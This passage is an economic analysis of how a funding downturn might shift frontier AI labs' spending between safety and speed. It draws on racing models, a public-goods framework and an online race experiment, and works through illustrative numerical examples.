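A proportional cut can make A safer or more dangerous, depending on θ. The value of θ matters much less if A cuts safety first, because A's odds then get worse by about a third in both columns.

It is unclear which side of the line real labs are on. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improve at similar rates as the models get larger. This suggests that α and β may be close, but gives little information about θ. If the market rewards only systems that are both capable and safe, θ could even be negative, in which case more expensive compute would reduce safety.

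The paper also considers a change in the price of compute for only one of two developers. As that developer's compute gets cheaper, overall safety at first declines, unless θ is low. Once compute is cheap enough, the rival can barely compete, and the favoured developer can be very safe. This implies that a moderate price rise for A could improve overall safety if A and its rival are close. If A was far ahead because of cheap compute, losing that advantage could make the race more dangerous.

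Jensen and colleagues checked these results numerically for many parameter values but did not prove them. They also assume that developers cannot leave the race and buy as much compute as they think worthwhile. This excludes labs that want more compute but cannot borrow the money, which are probably common in a downturn.

### A downturn in the hurdle formula

The effect of a downturn on Gan's racing hurdle, *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, depends largely on what happens to the prize share π. This share equals Π/(Π + *NB*), where Π is the value of the prize and *B* is what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. With three labs and a prize worth three times *B*, π is 0.5.

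Gan does not calculate the effects of a downturn. The figures below are illustrative calculations using his formula, still with three labs and a contest sensitivity (κ) of 0.075.

| What changes | *r* per month | π | Hurdle per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25% | 0.5 | 8.25% |
| Investors demand twice the return | 0.5% | 0.5 | 9% |
| The prize loses a third of its value | 0.25% | 0.4 | 6.75% |
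| Both of the above | 0.5% | 0.4 | 7.5% |
| The prize and the labs' other value both fall by a third | 0.25% | 0.5 | 8.25% |
| Only the labs' other value falls by a third | 0.25% | 0.6 | 9.75% |

A general fall in the value of AI companies might therefore not slow the race. The race slows if the prize for leading loses a larger share of its value than the rest of the business does. If customers cut their spending now but investors still expect the eventual leader to make very large profits, π goes up and the labs race harder.

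If only A's investors demand a higher return, A's hurdle rises to 9 percent, while B's and C's stay at 8.25 percent until the labs respond to one another. A change in the prize would normally affect all three labs, since they compete for the same prize.

The risk of bankruptcy could matter far more than the cost of capital. Suppose A has a 3 percent chance each month of running out of money before it finishes, in which case it gets nothing. Each month of delay then reduces A's expected payoff by 3 percent on top of ordinary discounting, so its effective *r* is 3.25 percent. This raises its hurdle to 17.25 percent, more than double the original.

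The hurdle measures how much a lab wants speed, but not what the lab would cut to get it. The model fixes the safety share, so A's higher hurdle shifts compute from customers to capability research. A real lab that needs its customers' money might take the compute from safety instead.

### Runway, debt and the choice to wait

A short runway, the time until a lab's cash runs out, can lead the lab to choose speed over safety. Suppose A can pay for only one of two projects, each costing 1. A safety project would prevent losses of 3 in two years, while an earlier release would bring in 2 within nine months. A lab with secure funding chooses the safety project. If A has only an even chance of surviving for two years, the safety project is worth 1.5 to it, so it chooses the release.

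Debt can also encourage A to take risks. Say A owes lenders 20 next year. If it tests its model properly, the company will be worth 18, all of which goes to the lenders. If it rushes the release, there is a 40 percent chance that the company will be worth 40 and a 60 percent chance that it will be worth nothing. The rushed release is worth 16 on average, less than the careful one, but the owners prefer it because it gives them 8 on average instead of nothing. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. The lenders and anyone the model harms bear the loss.

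Both arguments have limits. A lab that depends on investors' confidence may not survive a scandal, so it has a reason to keep funding the tests that prevent one. Lenders can see the temptation to gamble and may set conditions on their loans. Managers who expect to work in the industry again may not want to gamble. These limits are weaker for catastrophic risks, because neither investors nor lenders can easily tell whether a lab has cut its work on them. Studies of financially pressed firms in other industries give some evidence of which motives tend to be stronger.

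Caution can also make financial sense. When an investment is irreversible and its result is uncertain, a firm can gain by waiting to learn more. A downturn makes the future less certain, so labs might delay releases and use the time for safety work.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this reasoning can fail in a race for AGI. In the paper's model, two players decide when to deploy an AGI worth *V*. The leader pays a cost *I*, and the follower gets a share *S* of the value. The system is safe with probability *p*, and otherwise both players lose *D*.

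- The leader expects (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*.
- The follower expects *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*.

A player faces the same expected loss from catastrophe whether it leads or follows, so that loss doesn't affect which it prefers. Leading is better once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*p*). With *I* = 10, *S* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.5, that threshold is 25. But if *D* is 40, the leader does not expect to make a profit until *V* reaches about 67. When *V* is between 25 and 67, each player would deploy even though it expects a loss, because following would be worse. Tan calls this range the suicide region. A larger *D* widens it without raising the threshold of 25.

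Uncertainty about the future value of AGI does not appear in the threshold, but it may still affect racers. Tan compares payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves the value of waiting to future research. He also cites earlier work by Weeds in which enough uncertainty leads both competitors to delay.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other immediately deploys an equally dangerous system. If both waited a year and used it to raise *p* from 0.5 to 0.6, each player's expected loss from catastrophe would fall from 20 to 16. The size of *D* would then matter a great deal. Tan's argument is therefore strongest when a rival is about to deploy, and weaker when both labs are still years from deploying.

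In his model, a fall in funding can change a lab's decision to deploy or wait even without uncertainty. Suppose the value of AGI drops from 30 to 24. A lab with secure funding now prefers to wait, because its threshold for deploying is 25. A lab that would go bankrupt while waiting cannot expect the follower's share, so its threshold is only about 22 and it deploys. The same downturn can therefore slow the industry while making its weakest lab more reckless.

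### Which uses of compute give way

So far we have assumed that A can save money by cutting any part of its budget. But labs commit to paying for compute long before they use it. According to Anthropic's filing, as reported in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the company buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments. If such a lab cuts safety compute, it saves no cash at first and only frees chips for customers or capability research. Cutting safety staff does save cash, so a lab that suddenly runs short of money may cut staff before compute.

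In the same paper, Gan asks which use of compute should be cut to allow more safety research. A regulator tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how long progress is delayed. Taking compute from customers reduces the service they get but does not slow development. Taking it from capability research delays better models but gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability.

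Gan compares taking compute for safety from capability research with taking it from customers, when capability research has 50 percent of compute, safety about 15 percent and customers about 35 percent. A unit taken from capability research reduces hazard by 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers. Which source sacrifices less service depends on how much compute customers could use once development is finished. If they could use more than 63.5 percent of all compute, they lose more service from a delay in development than from giving up compute now, so the compute should come from them. Below that level, capability research should contribute too.

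The answer also depends on how much compute research already has. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Given that share, Gan finds that capability research is the cheaper source of compute for safety, even if customers could use all the compute freed by cutting it. He also cites Anthropic's figure that safety used about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026. One week is weak evidence, but it suggests that a small cut to capability research could free enough compute for a large increase in safety work.

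The comparison leaves out revenue. The model has no prices, and the lab in it has no interests of its own. Lab A's compute for serving customers also earns the money that pays for everything else. If each unit earns 1.5, moving 2 units from customers to safety would cut A's revenue by 3, and its budget would fall from 32 to 29 unless investors made up the difference. Taking the 2 units from capability research instead would cost no revenue today, although A might fall behind.

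Scarce revenue is therefore a reason for A to take compute for safety from capability research. But it also gives A a reason to move compute from both kinds of research to customers. A earns the same revenue whichever kind it cuts more. Cutting mostly capability research slows A's development but preserves its safety work, while cutting mostly safety keeps A closer to its rivals, which will tempt a lab that fears losing the race.

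This assumes that customers want the extra compute. Anthropic says that demand has historically exceeded its capacity, but a deep downturn could leave chips idle. Safety research could then use them with little loss of sales, as long as the lab still had the staff. Anthropic also warns in the same filing that its leased or dedicated infrastructure may be badly suited to its needs if they change, so not every idle chip would be useful.

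A downturn that stops the construction of new data centres would also increase the delay a lab faces when it shifts resources from speed to safety. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, and a lab that halves its capability research share finishes 4.1 months later. The delay is that short because the lab has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages. If compute did not grow, the same cut would delay the lab by 7.5 months. A would then fall further behind its rivals for each unit it moved from speed to safety, unless they slowed down as well.

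A might plan to cut safety now and restore it when funding recovers. Gan's results suggest that this would sacrifice a lot of protection for the money saved, because safety knowledge protects more the earlier a lab acquires it. Under his baseline assumptions, the best plan starts with a high ratio of safety compute to customer compute and lowers it by at least 10 percent a month. A lab that suspends safety research during a downturn does the reverse. Even if it later makes up all the missing work, it will have had less protection while developing its models in the meantime.

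## Whether rivals follow one developer's cut

Suppose lab A's budget shrinks and it cuts safety first. It now spends 4 on safety and 28 on speed, while labs B and C still have 40 each and have each been spending 10 on safety. Competition can lead B and C to cut their safety spending, keep it the same or raise it, and much depends on whether A has become slower, less safe or both.

### Two cases with A at 4

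Two invented rules show how much the response matters. Under both rules, 10 each is the equilibrium before A's cut.

If safety spending is a complement, let each lab spend 5 plus a quarter of what the other two spend together. When A drops to 4:

1. B and C each see the others' total fall from 20 to 14, so they cut to 8.5.
2. Each then sees that the other has cut too, and goes down to about 8.1.
3. The cuts get smaller until both labs spend 8, where the rule is satisfied: 5 + (4 + 8)/4 = 8.

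If each lab's safety spending substitutes for the others', each might spend, for example, 15 minus a quarter of the others' total. B and C then first raise their spending to 11.5, but each lowers it slightly on seeing the other spend more, and they settle at 11.2.

| Response of B and C | Safety spending of B and C, each | Safety spending of all three labs | Speed spending of B and C, each | A's shortfall in speed spending |
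|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 24 | 30 | 2 |
| Complements | 8 | 20 | 32 | 4 |
| Substitutes | 11.2 | 26.4 | 28.8 | 0.8 |

Developer A cut its safety spending by 6. If rivals' safety spending complements A's, B and C cut another 4 between them, and the industry's total falls from 30 to 20. If it substitutes for A's, B and C together spend 2.4 more, and the total falls to 26.4.

The last column shows how the rivals' response affects lab A. A cut safety to stay close to its rivals, but if they cut too, it ends up 4 behind instead of 2. If they spend more on safety, A is almost level. So a lab gains least from cutting when its rivals follow, which is also the response that reduces total safety the most. This could discourage a lab that has a choice, but not one that has run out of money.

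The fraction of a quarter is arbitrary. If each lab instead responded to half of the others' total, B and C would cut to 4 as well in the complements case, and the industry would spend 12. In the substitutes case they would rise to 12 each, for a total of 28. Both cases also assume that a lack of money holds A at 4. With complements and the original fraction of a quarter, A would otherwise spend 9 when its rivals spend 8, so once its funding recovered, all three would return to 10.

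### What decides the direction

When developer A cuts its safety spending, its rival B will also cut if A's cut makes B's own safety spending less worthwhile, and will spend more if A's cut makes it more worthwhile.

Polborn's model is an extreme case of complements, in which only the laxest developer creates danger. In it, B and C would loosen their restrictions to match A's, provided the group can stay at that level.

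Competition for customers can also lead rivals to spend more on safety when one developer cuts back. If a firm in Tsoy's model cuts safety, its accident costs rise and it loses business to the others. With more sales, they gain more from making each sale safer, so their best response is to invest more. Tsoy does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from his profit formula. For example, suppose three firms sell moderately similar products and have costs equal to a fifth of the highest price any customer would pay. If one firm's costs rise to three tenths of that price, safety work becomes about 4 percent more profitable for the others.

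The effect is small, and customers would not leave A over a cut in its research on rare catastrophes, which they could not detect.

Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model of an AI race gives a third answer. If the teams know each other's capabilities and A is in second place, the leader can take more precautions without losing the race when A falls further behind. A's precautions don't appear in the formula for the leader's, so the leader would respond if A slowed down but not if A cut safety.

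Concern for reputation could lead a rival either to cut its own safety spending or to maintain it. If regulators and recruits judge each lab against the others, one lab's cut lowers the standard, and a rival can cut without standing out. But the rival could also advertise that it has kept its safety teams and hire the people the first lab dismissed.

### When A slows down

Gan works out how rivals respond when one lab holds back on capability research. If A slows down, B becomes more likely to win the prize. This has two effects on what B gains from being another month ahead:

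- With three or more labs, B's chance moves closer to one half, where an extra month changes it more. This is a reason to speed up.
- B already expects to win more, so the same addition to its chance is a smaller proportional gain. B also has more to lose in a catastrophe. This is a reason to slow down.

If *N* labs start out nearly level and one slows down a little, its rivals also slow down when the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. The threshold is 0 for two labs, so a single rival always slows down too. It rises to 3 for three labs, 8 for four and 15 for five.

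The illustrative figures below use Gan's formula for three labs. They show how much one more month of lead adds to B's expected payoff before and after a setback at A raises B's chance of winning from a third to 40 percent.

| Prize relative to what each lab keeps | Gain at a 33% chance | Gain at a 40% chance | B's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% | 1.29% | Faster |
| 3 | 2.50% | 2.45% | Slightly slower |
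| 6 | 3.33% | 3.18% | Slower |

Gan holds one lab at a lower level of capability research and calculates what its two rivals do. In the baseline, all three labs put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. The baseline ratio is exactly 3, so a very small slowdown by one lab has no effect on the other two. A large slowdown makes them slow down somewhat.

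| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three adopt the restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

When one of the three labs almost stops, risk falls by 27 percent as much as it would if all three did the same. Most of this reduction comes from that lab's own restraint. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the probability of catastrophe would have been about 61 percent, so their slowing down accounts for only about 4 of the 18 percentage points of risk reduction.

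A's restraint leaves B and C racing much harder than A's closure would, at least if hazard adds up across labs as Gan assumes. In the same model, two labs racing without a third put only 11 percent of compute into capability research, compared with 35 percent when A holds back but keeps running. B and C gain about 2.5 percent from each month they save in either case, but each counts only a third of the industry's hazard as its own while A is running, and half once A is gone.

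A loss of 8 from a budget of 40 is a much smaller change than any in his table. We can use his formulas to roughly estimate the size of the effect for each of A's three ways of cutting, if we assume that A's research compute stays lower by the same proportion throughout the takeoff period.

| A's choice | A's speed spending | Month in which A finishes | A's chance of the prize | Each rival's chance |
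|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 30 | 18.0 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Safety protected | 22 | 19.8 | 30.4% | 34.8% |
| Proportional cut | 24 | 19.3 | 31.2% | 34.4% |
| Safety cut first | 28 | 18.4 | 32.7% | 33.7% |

In this model, A's trouble gives B and C hardly any reason to change pace, whichever way A cuts. Even if A protects its safety budget, it finishes less than two months late, and B's gain from another month of lead stays at about 2.5 percent. That gain would change by only about a hundredth of its value if the prize were equal to what each lab keeps, or six times as large. A's delay is small because Gan assumes that doubling research compute makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast. If A lost the funding for a whole generation of models, its rivals would have much more to respond to.

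### When A becomes less safe but no faster

A cut in safety makes A more dangerous to B and C, and it may seem obvious that they would react. In Gan's payoff function, they have no reason to. Lab B's expected payoff is

*U* = e^(−(*a* + *b* + *c*)) × e^(−*rT*) × (Π*p* + *K*).

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the hazards that the three labs add to the industry's total, *r* is the discount rate and *T* is the month in which B finishes. The prize is Π, B's chance of winning it is *p*, and *K* is what B keeps whoever wins. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

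ln *U* = −*a* − *b* − *c* − *rT* + ln(Π*p* + *K*).

B finds its best response by working out how a small change in its own spending would change this sum. Its spending affects *b*, *T* and *p* but not *a*, so *a* drops out of the calculation, and B's best choice is the same whether A is careful or reckless.

Suppose A's cut doubles *a* from 0.04 to 0.08. Each of B's options is now worth about 4 percent less, because B is more likely to lose everything in a disaster at A. If B's two best plans were worth 100 and 98 before the cut, they are now worth 96.1 and 94.2, so the same plan is still better.

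Gan notes that the survival terms separate across labs in this way and uses this to study speed. He fixes each lab's safety share, so the application to safety spending is derived from his formula but is not a result of his paper. If the labs chose their safety spending, *b* would depend on B's safety as well as its speed, but *a* would still drop out.

A's speed matters to B because it changes *p*. If A kept its old budget and moved 6 from safety to speed, it would finish a month earlier, and each rival's chance of winning would fall from 33.3 to about 32.5 percent. B and C would then respond to a faster competitor. In the downturn, A's speed spending still falls from 30 to 28, so its safety cut only limits how much it slows down.

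The result depends on how the danger works. If only the laxest lab can cause a catastrophe, as in Polborn's model, the hazards are no longer additive, and A's cut makes B's caution useless. If B can escape the danger by finishing first, for example because its own system could then protect it from A's, an extra hazard of 0.04 a year at A would be a reason to hurry. It would have the same effect as adding about 0.33 percentage points to B's monthly discount rate, which would raise B's racing hurdle from about 8.3 to 9.3 percent a month. B may also have relied on safety findings that A no longer produces, in which case the cut reduces B's protection separately from any effect on the race.

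### Whether a threat to follow keeps labs careful

B might also make it a policy to match whatever A does, so that A gains nothing by cutting. Such reciprocity often sustains cooperation when the same players meet repeatedly. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked in *To regulate or not* whether it would also work in a technology race.

The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy others who earn more rather than calculate a best response. A hundred developers meet in pairs and race over many rounds, using one of three strategies. *Always Safe* developers take precautions in every round, and *Always Unsafe* developers never do. *Conditionally Safe* developers take precautions in the first round and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round. An unsafe developer works *s* times as fast as a safe one. A developer that never takes precautions has a probability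 *p* of suffering a setback and losing everything it has earned. This probability is proportionally lower for a developer that is unsafe only some of the time.

When the race is short, the final prize matters far more than the income from each round. The payoffs, measured per round of safe work with a prize of 1, then give two thresholds.

1. Two safe developers each earn 1/2, since they share the prize.
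2. Two unsafe developers finish *s* times as fast and avoid a setback with probability 1 − *p*, so each earns *s*(1 − *p*)/2. Safety is better for both if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*.
3. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one wins the whole prize and earns *s*(1 − *p*), while the safe one gets nothing.
4. A developer that is equally likely to meet either kind therefore does better by being safe only if 1/2 exceeds 3*s*(1 − *p*)/2, which means *p* must be above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

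If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the thresholds for the risk of a setback are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, all the developers would be better off working safely, but imitation leads most of them to work unsafely. Below 33 percent, unsafe development is better for the developers as a group. The calculation counts only their payoffs, so it cannot show that unsafe development is better for the public.

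Conditional safety does not change these thresholds. A Conditionally Safe developer that meets an Always Unsafe one falls behind in the first round, then matches its opponent's speed and never catches up. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) analyses another version of the model, in which behaviour changes sharply with the risk of a setback. The population is Always Unsafe 81 percent of the time when the risk is 75 percent, but never when it is 90 percent, where the other two strategies share the time equally.

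In a long race, income from each round matters more than the distant prize. A Conditionally Safe developer therefore gives up little by losing the first round, and it avoids losing more ground in later rounds by matching its opponent. This strategy helps keep unsafe development rare, and it does better than unconditional safety when outsiders seldom catch unsafe developers.

A downturn could make reciprocity more effective if it delays the prize while customers keep paying. If it mainly reduces what customers pay, the prize becomes relatively more important, and reciprocity works less well. The threat to match a cut can only influence a lab that has a choice. If A cuts safety because it cannot pay for it, B's policy of matching only leads B to cut too.

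Strict matching can also keep a temporary cut going. Suppose labs A and B each copy the other's last move, and a cash shortage forces A to be unsafe for one round. In the next round, A returns to safety but B copies A's unsafe move. A then copies B, and they take turns being unsafe for as long as they follow the rule. A partial response, like the quarter in the three-lab example, fades over time.

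B has other ways to influence A. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds developers that stay safe but slow down an unsafe opponent, for example by reporting it or refusing to collaborate. Punishing an opponent also slows the punisher. If the prize is large and punishment slows both developers equally, by enough to stop the unsafe one, safe development prevails whenever the risk of a setback is above the lower threshold, 33 percent in the example. Below that threshold, unsafe development can still prevail. But punishment this severe also stops the punisher, and few companies would accept that. Developers in the model can also reward a safe opponent by helping it work faster, perhaps by lending it staff or sharing knowledge. That would suit a lab short of money better than punishment would.

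### An experiment with 172 pairs

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned this model into a game for people recruited online. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant's company. In every round, both players simultaneously chose to develop their technology safely or unsafely. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps.

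In each round, the players also earned 1 unit each if both were safe and 2 each if both were unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

Being unsafe exposed the winner to a setback that wiped out all earnings from the race. The probability was the proportion of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A loser faced no such risk. The paper's formulas give these expected earnings for players who never change their choice:

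| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum is 60 or 90 percent, a player who must be either always safe or always unsafe does best by matching the opponent. The design therefore makes the players' safety choices complements. Real players can also switch between safe and unsafe play, so they can exploit an opponent who is always safe by being unsafe just once, which can win by half a step at little risk.

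Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected participants to make safer choices when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a person's general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants made unsafe choices 55.8 percent of the time in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent of the time in the 90 percent group, even though two players who were always unsafe in the 90 percent group would earn about a ninth of what two safe players would.

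The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its members were unsafe 64.0 percent of the time, significantly more often than the other groups in a simple comparison. But about 69 percent of this group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group. The differences between risk levels are no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics.

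The findings about following come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, which the researchers ran after seeing their predictions fail. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. For a player who had just chosen the safe option, was about level with the opponent and would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of choosing the unsafe one, the main regression implies a rise to about 65 percent. The researchers had planned a different type of regression, which allows some pairs to be more unsafe than others throughout. It implies a rise to only about 57 percent, which narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent following may therefore reflect differences between pairs, although a pair could also have become unsafe because its members copied each other early on.

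The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the title suggests. It depends on what the two players did in the previous round. These figures, calculated from the regression that also includes each player's first choice, show how being one step further ahead changes the odds of an unsafe choice:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe choice for each step ahead |
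|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Player safe, opponent unsafe | −8% |
| Player unsafe, opponent safe | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +23% |

After two safe choices, players who were behind were more likely to switch to an unsafe one. This result is barely significant, and it is not significant if the regression leaves out the first choice. After an unsafe choice, players who were ahead were more likely to make another. Together, the measured characteristics explain little of the variation from one decision to the next.

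A model with four strategies fits the broad pattern. The new strategy, added to the earlier three because many participants had done something similar, is to start unsafe and then copy the opponent. With strong imitation, Always Unsafe does best in the model at a maximum risk of 10 percent, the new strategy at 60 percent and Conditionally Safe at 90 percent. Conditionally Safe wins at 90 percent because, against an unsafe opponent, the player who starts safe stays half a step behind, loses the race and so avoids the setback. A lab that lost the race would still be exposed to a shared hazard.

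### From participants to companies

The experiment can show what people do when their rewards are known and nothing else connects them. This is hard to learn from companies because new regulations, changes in demand and many other influences also affect rivals' choices. People in the experiment acted unsafely more than half of the time despite a large private risk, which is some reason to doubt that fear of a disaster alone would keep labs careful.

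Participants had a few pounds at stake, and people might be more careful with a company's future. But executives can gain a lot from success while sharing losses with investors and the public, which could make them less careful. Companies also make such decisions through boards, lawyers and safety staff, and can talk to one another, while the participants were anonymous and couldn't communicate. These differences don't establish whether companies would follow a rival more or less than the participants did.

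Participants in the experiment saw their opponent's choice after every round, but B cannot see A's safety budget and would probably notice an earlier release first. B is therefore more likely to respond to A's speed than to its safety spending, unless staff leave or a disaster happens. Every unsafe choice in the experiment was also voluntary, while A is cutting because it is short of money. B may not see the cut as a decision to race, in which case it has less reason to cut its own safety spending.

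The analysis also cannot cleanly separate cause from effect, because each player's choices depended on everything both had done before. An experiment would come much closer to A's case if it took money from one randomly chosen player and let only some opponents see how that player cut back. Until someone runs one, the best evidence on whether companies follow a rival's cut is what AI developers have done when a rival changed its safety policy.

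## Who makes up the shortfall when safety is shared

Part of lab A's safety spending buys a public good, which others can benefit from without leaving less for anyone else. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that this gives developers a reason to free-ride by relying on what others spend. When A cuts its spending, B and C can rely on it less, which could lead them to spend more. Whether they do depends largely on how the labs' contributions combine.

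### Sum, weakest and best

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, describes two other rules. The smallest contribution sets the amount everyone gets under the weakest-link rule, and the largest sets it under the best-shot rule. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates all three rules with the defence of a city. The strength of a wall may depend on the total work of its builders or on the height of its lowest point. If the city has several walls, perhaps only the highest matters.

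The rules give very different results if A cuts its safety spending from 10 to 4 while B and C stay at 10.

| How contributions combine | Protection before | Protection after A's cut | Effect if B then spends 1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 30 | 24 | +1 |
| Weakest contributor | 10 | 4 | None |
| Best contributor | 10 | 10 | +1 |

The value of published research is closest to the sum of the labs' contributions, at least when they work on different problems. The same is true of training data that makes models safer, which *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives as an example of work on which developers can free-ride. Two labs that solve the same problem contribute less than the sum of their separate efforts, and if one lab finds a method that makes the others obsolete, only the best contribution counts. Exploratory research may need a large outlay before it produces anything, which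 *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives as one reason to expect that too little of it will be done. So if lab A abandons a project that costs 6, an extra 2 from lab B and an extra 2 from lab C may not replace it.

*Safeguards on a released model* are closer to the weakest-link rule when they protect against deliberate misuse. Someone whom B and C refuse to help with a biological weapon can try A, though poor safeguards would do little harm on a model too weak to help. The rule fits ordinary accidents badly, because customers don't seek out the lab with the worst filters. In that case, each lab's safeguards reduce the danger from its own model, and the dangers add up.

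Security against theft of model weights also follows the weakest-link rule if a thief would be satisfied with any leading model. If the thief wants B's model in particular, A's security is irrelevant. Good security can also redirect thieves. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) describe a burglar who chooses at random among identical houses. If one of three houses has a visible alarm, the chance that the burglar picks each of the others rises from a third to a half. Better security at B and C could likewise send more thieves to A when A is least able to keep them out.

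### When contributions add up

*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) sets out the standard model of voluntary contributions. Each contributor divides its income between its own use and the public good, taking the others' contributions as given. Here, the three labs divide their income between speed and shared safety. Suppose each lab gives the two equal weight, so that its payoff is its own speed spending multiplied by the total safety spending of all three.

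1. A lab has a budget of *w*, and its rivals spend *R* on safety between them. If it spends *g* on safety, its payoff is (*w* − *g*) × (*g* + *R*).
2. The two factors always add up to *w* + *R*, so their product is largest when they are equal. The lab therefore chooses *g* = (*w* − *R*)/2, as long as this is not negative.
3. In equilibrium, each lab's speed spending equals total safety spending, *G*. The three budgets together pay for 3*G* of speed and *G* of safety, so *G* is a quarter of the combined budgets.
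4. Each lab's safety spending is its budget minus *G*.

| Budgets of A, B and C | A's safety spending | Safety spending of B and C, each | Total safety spending | Each lab's speed spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 40 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 32, 40, 40 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 28 |
| 32, 32, 32 | 8 | 8 | 24 | 24 |

The labs could reach the second row by taking turns. Lab A first cuts to 6, its best response while B and C spend 20 between them. A and C now spend only 16 between them, so B goes up to 12, and C then goes up to 11. Since B and C now spend 23, A cuts again, to 4.5. Further turns bring the labs' spending closer to 4, 12 and 12.

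B and C replace 4 of the 6 units that A cuts. They take the money from their speed budgets, which leaves all three labs with 28 to spend on speed, so A is no longer behind. In effect, A has passed most of its loss on to its rivals. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, show that contributors with the same preferences do not care which of them receives extra income, and the same applies to a loss. B is therefore as badly off as if its own budget had fallen by 8 instead of A's.

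Total safety spending falls by a quarter of the industry's loss, so it falls by 2 if A alone loses 8 and by 6 if the three labs together lose 24. Which lab loses the money doesn't affect the total. If investors moved 8 from A to B, A would spend 2 on safety, B 18 and C 10, and the total would stay at 30. Economists call this neutrality, and it holds only if the same labs contribute before and after the change.

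A stops contributing if its budget falls below about 26.7. B and C then spend 13.3 each, and the total stays at 26.7 even if A closes and its entire budget of 40 is lost. If that loss were spread evenly over the three labs, the total would be only 20. In the model, the failure of one lab therefore does less damage to safety than an equal loss shared by all, because each remaining lab has only one rival to rely on instead of two.

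All of these totals are lower than the labs would choose together. Before the downturn, a joint choice would have each lab spend 20 on safety, for a total of 60, and raise each lab's payoff from 900 to 1,200. The labs may also give shared safety less than equal weight, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A different fixed weight would change the amounts spent, but as long as all three labs contribute, A's loss would still reduce safety spending by 6.7 percent, the same percentage by which it reduces the combined budgets.

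Varian instead assumes that each unit of effort costs a contributor the same however much it has already spent. This leads to more extreme free-riding, because only the contributor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost pays. Suppose A wants a total of 30, B wants 26 and C wants 20. A pays for all 30. If a downturn lowers the total that A wants to 15, B takes over and pays for 26. If the downturn hits C instead, A still pays for all 30.

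### When the weakest or the best decides

Under the weakest-link rule, if A cuts its spending to 4, everyone's protection falls to 4. B and C gain nothing by spending more than A, so their best response is to cut to 4 as well, which brings the industry's total spending to 12.

But under this rule A also has a strong reason not to cut. If its payoff is speed multiplied by protection, it gets 22 × 10 = 220 by staying at 10 and only 28 × 4 = 112 by dropping to 4. A would match its rivals at any level up to 16, half of its reduced budget. An industry at 10 could stay there through the downturn unless A was forced to cut or expected B and C to cut. Varian finds that any number of identical contributors can reach the best joint outcome under this rule without an agreement, but they can also get stuck at a lower level.

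Under the best-shot rule, A's cut matters only if A was spending the most. It would be wasteful for all three labs to spend 10 each, and in equilibrium one lab pays for everyone. Suppose that lab is A and it spends 20. When its budget falls to 32, it cuts its spending to 16. If B took over and spent 20, its payoff would be 20 × 20 = 400, compared with 40 × 16 = 640 if it left the work to A. B would take over only if A spent less than 10, and even then it would prefer C to do it.

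Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the three rules with participants who moved one after another. Participants free-rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, as the theory predicts. This somewhat supports the ranking, but not the exact amounts calculated for the labs.

### When a rival's failure can still ruin you

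A lab may have less reason to protect itself if another lab's mistake could destroy it anyway. Kunreuther and Heal analyse this problem using the example of airlines that accept transferred luggage. An airline can screen its own passengers' bags, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag from an airline that doesn't screen its bags.

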